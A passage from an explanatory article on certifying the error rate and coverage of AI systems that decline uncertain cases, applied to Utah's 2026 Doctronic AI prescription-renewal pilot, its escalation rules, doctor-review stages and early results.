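P(selective risk ≤ α and coverage ≥ c) ≥ 1 − δ

where α is the target, c is now the lowest acceptable coverage, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The probability is over the random choice of calibration cases. The second condition rules out a system that declines everything.

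The coverage condition adds little to the work of certifying a system. If the threshold is fixed and the developer splits a 5% failure probability equally between the two conditions, a 0.1% error target takes 3,688 error-free answers instead of 2,995. If the system actually answers 60% of cases, about 800 cases give the developer a good chance of proving coverage of at least 55%. Experts don't have to label these cases, since anyone can see whether the system answered.

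In many applications no threshold will pass, as with the original score in the 10,000-case example at a 0.1% target. Reporting this failure is useful because the operator learns that the tool isn't ready before anyone reorganises a department around it.

A system could still meet a 60% minimum overall while declining every question in Wolof, so the minimum would have to apply to each group that matters. A minimum set too high also pushes the developer to automate cases that people handle better. Tan's requirement doesn't limit the total error rate either, because it sets c and α but not the fallback's error rate. Tan notes that the fallback's quality needs its own evidence. If that evidence limits the fallback's error rate on the declined cases to h, and h is above α, the total error rate is at most c · α + (1 − c) · h.

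Tan also excludes one-off decisions, because a statistical guarantee needs a population of similar cases. When a person accepts or rejects an AI's draft, Tan's framework guarantees only that someone with authority made the decision, not that it was right.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah became a test of these ideas when the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions there. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, sets the terms. The AI may renew about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

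A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor.

The agreement has the system escalate a case when

- its complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds"
- pieces of information conflict, such as a more recent prescription with a different dose
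- the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine.

Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The agreement lists the AI's approval rate and how often it agrees with doctors as benchmarks, which correspond roughly to coverage and selective risk, but it sets no required value for either. A second Utah pilot, for psychiatric medicines, has more concrete rules. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, that system must escalate at once if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

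#### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when doctors reviewed every decision. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed these cases. At least one doctor found renewal appropriate in 97% of all the cases where the AI recommended it.

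The AI escalated 28% of cases, and doctors judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious. That is about 9% of all cases, so better escalation could raise coverage from 72% to roughly 81%.

If every disagreement were an error, the selective risk would be 9%, or 3% after the second opinion. Neither figure is a true error rate, because doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board. The 97% agreement rate is also generous, because one favourable opinion overrides an unfavourable one. More reviews of the same kind couldn't establish an error rate of 0.1%, because the reference judgements are too uncertain.

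#### What 250 reviews can certify

Under the agreement, doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes out. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the prescription goes out. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the same first two stages. Fortune (2026) instead reports 250 renewals for each category of medicine, which would be a stronger test, followed by checks on 10%.

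Only renewals count towards the selective risk. If each patient makes one request and the AI approves 72% of requests, the exact binomial bound gives the following limits, even if doctors find no errors.

| Patients reviewed | Renewals among them | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 | 180 | 1.65% |
| First 1,250 | 900 | 0.33% |

The first stage can catch a badly flawed system but may miss a moderately flawed one. A system that wrongly renews one prescription in 200 has a 41% chance of getting through 180 renewals without an error. Certifying an error rate of 0.1% would take about 4,200 requests, more than three times as many as both stages combined. The second bound also assumes that the system doesn't change between the stages, but Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

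#### Errors that the review can't see

The reviewing doctors judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys have deteriorated and neither the patient nor the pharmacy record reveals it, the AI and the doctor can both approve a dangerous renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record might add, including laboratory results, blood pressure trends and notes that another doctor has stopped the medicine. It recommends encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their records or have a free video appointment.

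The memorandum also proposes escalation rules that don't depend on the model's confidence. Before renewing any of three drugs that raise the risk of bleeding, the system would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, new painkillers and planned surgery, among other things. A single "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Rules like these can catch a confident error if the patient knows the answers and gives them truthfully. The memorandum also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

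It is not known how the AI compares with ordinary practice. The memorandum describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of renewals with little individual review, though it says precise national data on this are limited. Nobody has published an error rate for the doctors who handle the escalated cases either. Without error rates for both ordinary practice and these doctors, nobody can calculate whether the pilot raises or lowers the total error rate. Declining cases also causes harm, since some patients whose renewal is delayed will stop taking their medicine.

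After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and rated the known disagreements as minor to moderate risks. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit on purpose. All of this comes from a period when doctors could stop a bad renewal, so it is weak evidence about what would happen without them.

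Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, and Doctronic expected to automate fully soon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). By October, Utah's programme included pilots by four companies (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). If Doctronic's system issued 20,000 renewals a year, reviewing 5% to 10% of them would mean 1,000 to 2,000 reviews. If a year of those reviews found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.30% with 1,000 reviews and 0.15% with 2,000, which still allows for 60 or 30 wrong renewals a year.
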